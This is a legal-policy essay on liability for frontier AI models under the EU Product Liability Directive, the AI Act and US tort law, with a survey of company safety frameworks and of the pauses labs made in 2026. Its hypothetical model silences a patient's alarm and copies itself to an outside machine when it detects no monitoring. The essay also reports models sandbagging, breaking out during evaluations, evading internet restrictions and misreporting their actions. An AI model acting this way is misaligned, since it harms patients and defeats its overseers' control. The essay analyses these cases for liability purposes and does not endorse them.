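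This argument makes the woman's case less certain than the bottle case. But the researchers had described a problem that could be expected in later, more capable models as well as the ones they tested, and Tesauro's single accessible opinion need only concern the product's *potential* danger. There were also 4,500 warnings from Heron itself. The provider would struggle to convince a court that the danger was unknown.

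### Why published warnings weaken the defence

A warning can defeat the defence with much less support than a method needs to count as state of the art under the Oxford memo's proposal. If a lone researcher posts a credible preprint describing how models like Heron could silence alarms, the AI Office might reasonably wait for a second laboratory to confirm it before changing what it expects of providers. But on Tesauro's view, the provider could no longer call the danger unforeseeable, even before that confirmation.

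Developers' own publications count too, such as OpenAI's report that Astra could sandbag without detection. If a later model did something similar and injured someone, the claimant's lawyer could begin by citing that report.

This may tempt developers to publish less, but doing so would give them little protection. Other laboratories and universities would go on publishing, and courts can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that her claim is plausible. Germany has extended this to third parties such as suppliers and service providers, which might include outside testers hired by the developer, though they may withhold their own trade secrets. Burton suggested that unpublished research inside a company's laboratory might count as inaccessible. That would help the company's competitors, but a court is unlikely to excuse the company for a danger that its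 own staff had found.

A company might also hope that warnings would lower the level of safety that people have a right to expect. People expect whisky to make them drunk, for example, so they cannot sue the distillery when it does. Burton accepted that a risk could count in this way if the public fully knew of it and accepted it. He thought this would take at least publicity and probably express warnings, and that even these might not be enough, because producers cannot exclude their liability by contract. Doctors' knowledge of the risk did not count against patients who had never been told about it.

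Heron's provider has the same problem. Its Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the patient has never read a paper about deceptive models. So warnings that only specialists read can defeat the provider's defence without reducing the safety that patients may expect.

### Control after release

Under the 1985 Directive, only knowledge available when the product went into circulation mattered. The new Directive also counts knowledge available while the product remains within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates. A provider that runs Heron on its own servers may keep control for years.

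Suppose a university publishes a paper on the fault with kilograms and pounds in April 2027, and the man receives the wrong dose in June. Under the old rules, the provider could point out that nobody knew of the fault in January. Under the new rules, it probably cannot use that defence, because it could have corrected Heron after the paper appeared.

The wording is awkward because it refers to knowledge at the time of release "or" during the period of control. If a manufacturer had to prove its case for only one of them, as it might argue, it could always choose the release date, and the added words about control would have no effect. It is also unclear whether the April paper could count against the provider if the man had received the wrong dose in March. A court should probably consider only what was accessible before the injury, since otherwise any discovery made before the trial would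 defeat the defence.

The Directive also limits a separate excuse, that the defect arose only after release. A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot use this excuse if the defect comes from an update or from the lack of a necessary safety update. The development risks defence remains available for software despite this limit. A safer model released later does not on its own prove that the earlier one was defective.

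If customers can download a model's weights, the provider can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The provider still has control on a literal reading of the law, because it can supply updates, but a court might think this unfair once customers have altered the model.

### Harm that the Directive does not cover

Only individuals, not companies, can claim compensation. They can recover for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and for loss of personal data. They can also recover resulting financial losses, such as an injured patient's lost wages.

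The Directive does not cover purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves its clients to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and the Directive would not help a client who lost only money. Suppose criminals used Heron to shut down a regional power grid. A man whose home ventilator stopped could claim for his injuries if he proved that a defect in Heron had caused them. A factory that lost a week's production could claim nothing under the Directive, although such losses might make up most of the cost of the attack.

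A manufacturer is also exempt if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This would probably exempt developers from liability for most accidents during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The Directive does not cover Hugging Face's losses anyway, because it is a company. A developer that had already started using the model commercially within the EU might not be exempt, since the first such use counts as putting it into service.

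For these losses, victims depend on contracts or on national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls for such rules. Italy has introduced its own. Since 30 September 2026, people harmed by AI systems there have been able to ask a court to order disclosure of evidence, rely on a rebuttable presumption of causation and claim directly against the liability insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*.

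### Does a breach of Article 55 prove a defect?

Proving that an AI model is defective can be very difficult, so Article 10 of the Directive gives claimants presumptions that the manufacturer may rebut. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use. It must also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The woman with the silenced alarm could probably use this last rule, because she cannot be expected to explain Heron's internal calculations. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions.

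A further presumption applies if the product breaches "mandatory product safety requirements" intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered. No court has decided whether Article 55 of the AI Act contains such requirements.

Article 55 is mandatory, and much of the Act follows the model of product safety law. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes the Act as a hybrid of product safety regulation and rules to protect fundamental rights. Since systemic risk includes large-scale harm to public health and safety, a claimant could argue that the legislators wrote Article 55 to prevent injuries.

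A provider would reply that Article 55 regulates what providers do, whereas the presumption applies only if the *product* breaks the rules. A model tested with outdated tools may still be safe. The provider could add that Article 55 protects against Europe-wide disasters, not against a silenced alarm in one hospital.

Whether a breach of Article 55 supports a presumption of defect may depend on which duty was breached. Failing to report serious incidents or to test a model with state-of-the-art tools shows little about how safe the model is. The duties to mitigate systemic risks and protect the model from attack are closer to requirements for the product itself. If a provider released a model without any safeguard against helping to make a pathogen, and people died in the resulting outbreak, a court could reasonably presume a defect. The woman in the hospital would have a weaker case, unless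 she could show that Heron silenced her alarm because of a loss of control that the provider should have mitigated. A breach of the Code alone would not be enough for either claim, because the Code is voluntary.

A provider can still raise the development risks defence when a defect is presumed. But a provider that breached Article 55 by using outdated tests would struggle to prove that the most advanced knowledge could not have revealed the defect, since it never used the methods that might have found it. A provider that used the best tests available would be better placed, but it could still lose, as the German bottler did despite seven inspections.

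## Does American law excuse a developer that did what its competitors did?

American lawyers also use the term "state-of-the-art defence", but in different senses. Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the rules vary by state. An injured person can usually sue both in negligence, for the developer's carelessness, and in strict liability, for a defect in its product. Proof that competitors did the same is useful evidence for the developer, but seldom a complete defence.

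### The tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. Around midnight, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of stronger winds earlier that night, but neither crew heard it because the only radios on board were the captains' own and did not work. A gale rose the next day and two barges sank.

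In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) held a tug owner liable for not supplying its tugs with radios, even though only one towing line did so. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Lawyers cite the case for the rule that custom, meaning what others in the trade usually do, is evidence of proper care but does not define it.

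Hand did not need his broader statement to decide the case. He found no general custom about radios, since some tugs had them and others did not, and he thought it enough to say that the owners who carried them were right. So the narrow holding is that a company cannot excuse skipping a precaution by pointing to competitors that also skip it when other competitors take it. That covers a developer that skips outside testing because two of its rivals do, when other rivals use it. The rule for a precaution that nobody takes comes from Hand's broader statement, which American courts have since widely accepted.

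The judgment also has a limit that helps developers. Hand stressed that a suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. It is much harder to call a technique an available device if it exists only in a preprint and nobody has run it on a frontier model.

Doctors are the usual exception to the rule, because courts mostly judge them by what competent doctors do. Frontier AI safety has very little of medicine's long training, licensing and settled practice, which weakens any argument that developers deserve the same deference because jurors cannot second-guess machine learning. Even doctors do not always receive that deference. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman under 40 an inexpensive and harmless glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test patients so young.

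A version of the custom argument has already appeared in the dispute over the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the company's reply that the state seems to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem all the leading laboratories have found. The reply was a press statement, not a legal defence, and OpenAI may only have meant that the whole industry needs common rules. Under Hand's rule, it would be a weak excuse unless no laboratory could have done better.

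Bonta's case does not depend on what other laboratories do. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's own report that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. That report could help the state by showing that OpenAI knows of the danger, but it could also help OpenAI by suggesting that there may be no reliable monitor for any laboratory to adopt. No court had ruled on the claims when the two articles appeared.

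### The boat without a kill switch

In product defect cases, "state of the art" can mean industry custom, what engineers could feasibly have built, or the most advanced knowledge anyone had. Terry remarks in *State of the Art Evidence* that the phrase makes a good slogan for manufacturers, since consumers often buy a product because its maker calls it state of the art.

The Texas Supreme Court separated the first two meanings in a case about a fishing boat. In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's boat hit a submerged stump and threw him into the water. The engine kept running, and the propeller killed him either when he fell or when the boat circled back. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, a cord that stops the engine if the driver falls out. Racing boats had used home-made versions for 30 years, and an inventor had applied for a patent on a simple one two months before Bailey's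 boat was sold. But he kept it secret until he received the patent in 1974, and the seller's witnesses said that nobody could have bought a kill switch at the time of the sale. The jury found that the boat was not defective.

In *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980), McGee held for the majority that the jury was entitled to hear the seller's evidence. He distinguished industry custom from the state of the art, which he defined as the "technological environment" when the product was made, including scientific knowledge, cost and the practical difficulties of applying an idea. Feasibility is therefore a matter of degree. The family's best evidence would have been that somebody was already using the safer design. The seller could reply that the design was not yet on sale, cost too much or made the boat less useful. McGee added that a product may be defective even if its maker took due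 care.

The dissent in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* objected that a shop's inability to buy a switch is weak evidence of what a manufacturer could have fitted. If shops couldn't buy switches only because manufacturers had not bothered with them, relying on this evidence would let manufacturers set their own standard of liability. The objection is stronger for frontier AI than for boats because only a handful of companies make the leading models. If none of them offers a safeguard, that may mean only that none wanted to pay for it.

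If one laboratory has a good detector for sandbagging and keeps it private, its rivals could argue under *Boatland* that the detector was unavailable to them, as the patented switch was to the boat seller. The laboratory that owns the detector could not make that argument, and if it left the detector out of its own product, a plaintiff would have strong evidence that a safer design was feasible.

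### Proving a safer design

Many states now require an injured plaintiff to identify a better design. The most influential statement of this test is section 2(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under section 2(b), a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The plaintiff does not have to show that anyone was selling the alternative. An expert's testimony that the manufacturer could practically have adopted it may be enough, even if no company had considered it. But if the defendant's product was the safest in use at the time, the plaintiff will find it much harder to prove that a safer design was practical.

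The test compares a product with what was possible in its own time. Ausness points out in *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!* that the Wright brothers' aeroplane had no seat belts, brakes, landing gear or even seats. It was extremely dangerous by modern standards, but no better aeroplane was available in 1903.

States differ on who has to prove what, and this could decide an AI case:

- In Texas, CLM's *Texas Product Liability Resources* explains, the plaintiff must prove that a safer alternative design existed.
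- In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the plaintiff need only show that the design caused her injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks, and the feasibility of a safer design is one factor among several. She can also win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, if everyday experience is enough to judge that.
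- In Florida, a statute tells juries to consider the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was made. But the state's Supreme Court decided in 2015 that plaintiffs do not have to prove an alternative design.

Suppose experts cannot say whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. A Texas plaintiff loses if they cannot prove there was a better design. In California, the same doubt may count against the developer, which has to prove that its design's benefits outweigh the risks.

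### Dangers that nobody knew about

The third meaning of "state of the art", the most advanced knowledge, matters most when a plaintiff claims that the manufacturer should have warned her. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled on such claims in two very different ways within two years.

*Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982) concerned workers who had become ill after handling asbestos. The manufacturers said they could not have warned the workers because nobody knew of the danger to them at the time. The court held that this was no defence. It thought that the companies could spread the cost of injuries through their prices, and that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered decades earlier. It also observed that the state of the art depends partly on how much an industry spends on safety research, so excusing ignorance would give companies less reason to look for dangers.

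In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had turned a child's teeth grey, the court this time held that a manufacturer has to warn only of dangers that it knew of or should have known of when it sold the product. The court held the manufacturer to the standard of an expert who keeps up with the science, and made it prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available. It did not overrule *Beshada*, but limited that ruling to the circumstances of the case. Most states now take an approach closer to *Feldman*.

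*Feldman* seems fairer in an individual case, because nobody can warn of a danger that nobody could have discovered. But the argument in *Beshada* about research applies well to frontier AI, where developers produce much of the knowledge about their own models' dangers. A developer that never studies how its model behaves when unobserved will know less, so it may have less to warn about. *Feldman* corrects for this only partly, by counting what an expert could have found out as well as what the company knew.

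Under California's version of the rule, from *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the test is what the "generally recognized and prevailing" best knowledge would have revealed. This is more generous to manufacturers than the EU's development risks defence, which a single accessible opinion may defeat. A lone preprint about models that silence hospital alarms might defeat the defence in the EU, while a Californian court could find that specialists did not yet generally recognise the danger.

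### When no safer design exists

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model, silences a patient's bedside alarm in an American hospital, although its developer has used every safeguard that any laboratory has. The patient's lawyer may not need to discuss alignment, because the developer could have denied Heron permission to change alarm settings. That would have taken little effort and still let Heron repair the hospital's computers. Like a kill switch, it requires no scientific breakthrough, and many accidents with AI agents will probably have a similarly simple remedy. A developer that overlooked such a remedy did not really use every available safeguard.

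The harder case is a failure that no permission setting would have prevented. Suppose Heron needs internet access to do the job customers pay for, and when it finds no sign of monitoring, it uses that access to copy itself to an outside machine. The copying overloads the hospital's servers, and a patient misses urgent treatment. No known training method would have made Heron reliable when it detects no monitoring. The patient's lawyer could still propose three alternatives.

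The most promising alternative is a version of Heron that works only inside the hospital's network, because it changes the product. The developer would reply that an agent without internet access is a different product. In *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court rejected a claim that a loader should have had a permanent protective frame. The loader had to fit into low spaces, and the court would not require a manufacturer to destroy a product's usefulness to make it safe. So the patient's lawyer would have to show that a confined Heron could still do most of the hospital's work. If a rival already sold a confined agent to hospitals, custom would help the patient instead of the developer.

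Another alternative is to release the model to fewer users. Choosing whom to sell to is not normally part of a product's design, but an AI developer that runs its model on its own servers uses software to check accounts and limit functions, and a court could treat those controls as design features. The lawyer would also have to show that the restriction would have prevented the injury. For example, limiting release to vetted hospitals would not have protected a patient whose hospital would have passed the vetting.

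The last alternative, not releasing Heron at all, is not an alternative design. The *Restatement* allows liability without an alternative design if a product is "manifestly unreasonable", meaning that its danger is so great and its value so small that nobody should sell it. Its example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets fast enough to injure children. New Jersey's court went further in 1983, in a case about a swimming pool with a slippery vinyl floor, and let a jury consider whether the pool's risks outweighed its value even if nobody could make a safer one. Four years later the legislature restricted such claims to products that are egregiously unsafe and have "little or no usefulness". An app whose only function is to make fake nude pictures of real people might qualify, but a model that repairs hospital computers would not, even if it were far more dangerous.

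Negligence law fills some of this gap because it applies to the developer's conduct, which includes releasing a model. In *The T.J. Hooper* the radio mattered only because a master who heard the forecast would have waited behind the breakwater. A frontier developer in the evidence gap will argue that no equivalent of the radio exists yet. But Hand also noted that four other tows had sheltered that day, partly because of a falling barometer and a forecast that was only mildly worrying. Heron's warnings were plainer, since it had written in most of its test runs that the situation might be a test. A jury could conclude that a prudent developer would have waited to release the model.

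Fifteen years after the tugboat case, Hand expressed the comparison as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*. Suppose that holding Heron back for six months would cost $200 million, including the benefits its customers would miss, and would avert a possible disaster costing $50 billion. Waiting is worth it if *P* is above 0.4%. If credible estimates of *P* range from one in 10,000 to one in 50, the expected loss is between $5 million and $1 billion, and the formula can justify either decision depending on the estimate used.

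In a negligence case the injured person normally has to prove that the developer was careless, so this uncertainty favours the developer. Judges have also been reluctant to find a company negligent merely for selling a useful and lawful product, and tend to leave banning such products to legislators. On a strict reading, the EU's Code of Practice instead puts the burden of that uncertainty on the signatory that wants to go ahead.

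### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict liability applies only to products, and developers argue that a chatbot is a service or a form of speech. The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit filed in a Florida federal court by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself after conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the claims, holding that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included a failure to check users' ages, chatbots with human mannerisms and no way to exclude indecent content.

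Lawyers read the ruling differently. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) presents it as extending earlier social media rulings to AI, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that the product question remained open. These readings are closer than they sound, because the judge did decide the point, but only to let the case continue, a stage at which courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. Character.AI and Google settled in January 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*, so nobody had to prove that a safer app was feasible or explain what competing apps did. The same article describes a lawsuit by Kentucky that also calls the company's products defective. It is uncertain whether that case will test the point, because Character.AI has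 since declared bankruptcy, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

The distinction between design and content has also held up at trial, though not in an AI case. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of any content. Meta said it expected an appeals court to overturn the ruling.

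OpenAI faces a larger group of cases over ChatGPT, which a California judge ordered coordinated in February 2026 (Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*). The order is procedural and does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve lawsuits in the group. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts because OpenAI designed it to please its users. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service". It made a similar argument in three lawsuits about a mass shooting at Florida State University, telling a federal court in October that ChatGPT cannot be a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says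 Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Some plaintiffs already argue about the state of the art, though not always by that name. Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents rely on OpenAI's published rules for its models. The rules forbid the models to reproduce copyrighted text whatever the user asks, but give less weight to guidance on medical advice. The parents' lawyers conclude that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".

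This is the kind of evidence that McGee considered strongest, a safer design that the defendant itself already uses. It is not conclusive, because the two safeguards may differ in how hard they are to build and how much they reduce the model's usefulness. Refusing to copy out a novel takes little away from a model, but refusing every question about medicines would make it useless to many of the 300 million people who, by OpenAI's count, ask it about health each week. The parents could propose a narrower safeguard, such as a firm rule against planning a patient's withdrawal from a prescribed drug without a doctor.

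Custom can also work against a developer. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died after taking a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had allegedly recommended, accuse OpenAI of skipping necessary tests to keep up with Google. If they can show that competitors ran those tests, OpenAI will find it hard to call the omission reasonable. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that they also want the court to pause the launch of ChatGPT Health. They cite a California law that prevents AI companies from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously, but a developer can still argue under that law that no safer design was feasible.

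Free speech may be a bigger obstacle to liability than the state of the art. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes a case in which two people needed liver transplants after trusting a mushroom guide. A federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, for fear of discouraging authors. If judges see a chatbot's answers the same way, it will not matter whether a better safeguard existed. FIRE accepts that an AI agent that takes action in the world may be different. Heron's silencing of an alarm is more like a fault in a machine than an error in a book.

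### Three state statutes

Legislators could set the benchmark in statute, but the main state laws on frontier AI mostly leave it to developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice, but the law sets no minimum level of testing or protection and no limit on the risk. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading claims about it, but a developer that follows a modest framework has complied.

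New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had used the best methods available. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced this outcome standard with duties similar to California's, so New York, like California, sets no external minimum for safety.

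Illinois's SB 315 also relies on audits. An audit makes a developer's claims more believable, but how strict it is depends on what the auditor checks. Auditors who compare a company with its own framework can show that it kept its promises, but a company with a weak framework would still pass. Auditors could enforce a minimum by applying an outside standard, if someone has written a good enough one.

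Compliance with a safety statute is normally evidence in the developer's favour but not a defence. Under section 4 of the *Restatement*, a jury may consider compliance and still find the product defective, unless the legislature has provided otherwise. SB 53 does not make compliance a defence, and its duties apply in addition to those under other laws. Under the ordinary rule, passing an audit in Illinois would be good evidence of care but would not make the developer immune from liability.

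In 1932, Hand held that a federal statute requiring some ships to carry radio transmitters had no bearing on the tugs, because its purpose was to let ships call for help, not to let them hear forecasts. Likewise, a developer that has published its framework and filed every report has not thereby shown that its safeguards were good enough. Florida comes closest to offering a defence, since its courts presume that a product is not defective if it met government safety rules. But those rules must be a condition of selling the product and must aim to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A law that mainly regulates what developers publish is unlikely to qualify.

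## Can developers lower or raise the standard by what they do?

Under the state laws on frontier AI, developers mostly write the frameworks that officials and auditors then hold them to. They also have a less obvious influence wherever the legal standard depends on industry practice. If eight laboratories all hire outside testers, one that stops looks careless, but once seven have stopped, the eighth's testing looks excessive. A standard based on what the leading companies do can therefore fall even when nobody has learned anything new about safety.

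American custom is the easiest standard for developers to change, because it consists of what companies actually do. If most of them drop a precaution, a jury will hear that most companies do without it, although *The T.J. Hooper* lets the jury find that the whole industry has fallen behind. Best practice under the Code depends instead on what providers *accept* as the best methods. A provider that cuts a three-week test to one week to save money, and admits that three weeks work better, has not changed best practice. But a provider is more likely to justify the cut by calling one week sufficient, and if other providers agree, the standard drops.

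The state of the art should not fall when every provider stops using an effective method. If researchers have shown that a third week of testing finds faults that the first two miss, that stays true even if no provider tests for a third week anymore. This is a good reason to ask the wider expert community, not the providers, to validate the forefront, as Eder and colleagues do. Providers could then raise the standard by proving that a better method works, but could not lower it by abandoning a proven one.

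Developers would keep some indirect influence over the standard. Outsiders can seldom try a new method on a frontier model without the developer's help, so a company that grants less access slows research on such methods. And the easiest way to show that providers could adopt a measure is to point to a provider that already has.

Companies borrow from each other's safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. In its announcement of the third version, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that such policies helped inform the laws that now require them. Anthropic has an interest in claiming this influence, but OpenAI partly confirms it. In footnotes to its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that two of its standard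 reports parallel Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework informed some of its criteria. A company that weakens its policy could influence others in the same way.

### Clauses about competitors

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in force since 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard but turned some planned ones into recommendations for the whole industry. One of these was Security Level 4, the second-highest level on RAND's scale for protecting model weights.

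Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish. Second, ambiguous evidence made it hard to persuade governments and competitors to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND describes its highest security level as "currently not possible" and says reaching it will likely require help from national security agencies.

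The company could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It deserves credit for that, because openly dropping a pledge is less misleading than quietly making it meaningless.

These reasons rest on an argument about competition. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

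Some commitments remain, but they depend on what competitors do:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model capable enough to automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary.
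- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The main problem is the gap between the first two commitments. Suppose two developers have models that can automate AI research, and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic is then not alone in the lead, and not all of its rivals are careful, so neither promise to delay applies. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Since April it has also said that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it has not committed to doing so.

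Critics saw version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a broken promise. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding on the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic cannot.

For the Code, however, the retreat may have lowered the standard less than critics fear. Anthropic still publishes the stronger measures and presents them as what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", so it evidently still accepts them as the best methods. The AI Office could cite these recommendations against a signatory that claimed weaker measures were best practice.

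OpenAI had added a competitor clause ten months earlier. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under its own conditions, it must carefully confirm that the rival's release has changed the risks, announce publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, conclude that the adjustment does not significantly increase the overall danger, and still protect its own models better than the rival does.

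The conditions are sensible, but they leave developers considerable room to weaken their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 95% of requests for help with network attacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 70% and still be more protective than its rival. It could also argue that the overall risk had barely changed, because attackers already had the rival's model. A third company could then make the same argument by pointing to two lax competitors. Each reduction might be harmless by itself, but all the companies would drift towards the least careful one's level of protection.

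The Code contains a similar clause. Commitment 6, in Zacherl's copy, exempts a model from all the Code's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense because a thief would have no reason to steal a model worse than one available for free. But the downloadable model need not have undergone any risk assessment. A developer that has never signed the Code could release its model's weights and so exempt every signatory's weaker models from the security measures. The exemption does not cover safety mitigations such as output filters.

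Commitment 4, under which signatories decide whether to proceed, contains nothing comparable. They must determine whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and a rival's carelessness does not change the risks from their own model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code, so neither can use its voluntary policy to avoid making that determination. OpenAI keeps a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its duties under the AI Act, and Anthropic also addresses legal requirements outside its scaling policy. This separation lets a company loosen its voluntary promises without changing its legal ones. The AI Office likewise holds that developers may use marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances.

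### Would a lone pause backfire?

Anthropic's argument is worth answering even if the Code leaves no room for it, because a rule that made the world less safe would be a bad rule. The argument depends on how long the pause lasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week pause would use up about half the lead, and a year-long pause would probably let a rival take the lead.

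The argument for carrying on also depends on the rival being less careful. Every developer can believe it is the responsible one, and if five do, all five will carry on for the sake of safety. The claim about research is weaker than it looks for short pauses, because a developer can study the models it already has, but it is stronger for long pauses, since findings about an old model may not hold for a much more capable one.

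The events of 2026 partly tested the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic both held work back several times, and neither cited the other's carelessness as a reason to stop holding back. But both had suffered break-ins by their own models during evaluations, which gave each company its own reason to slow down, so their restraint may not show that one company's pause encourages another's.

### What the companies held back in 2026

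| When | What the company held back | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) to prepare its latest models for release | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic: external cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | Break-ins during its own evaluations | Several weeks for the training environments |
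| September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training got past internet restrictions and questioned a public chatbot | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results on alignment tests | It dropped the release |
| November | Anthropic: pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, of its next frontier model | A higher safety standard, not an incident | At least six weeks |

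The clearest case is OpenAI's decision to pull GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less consistently honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further and build later versions from it. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the decision was part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

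In early December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that its pause had hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

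Anthropic's November delay differs from the rest because, according to Amodei, neither an incident nor a credible concern about one caused it (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*). The company moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

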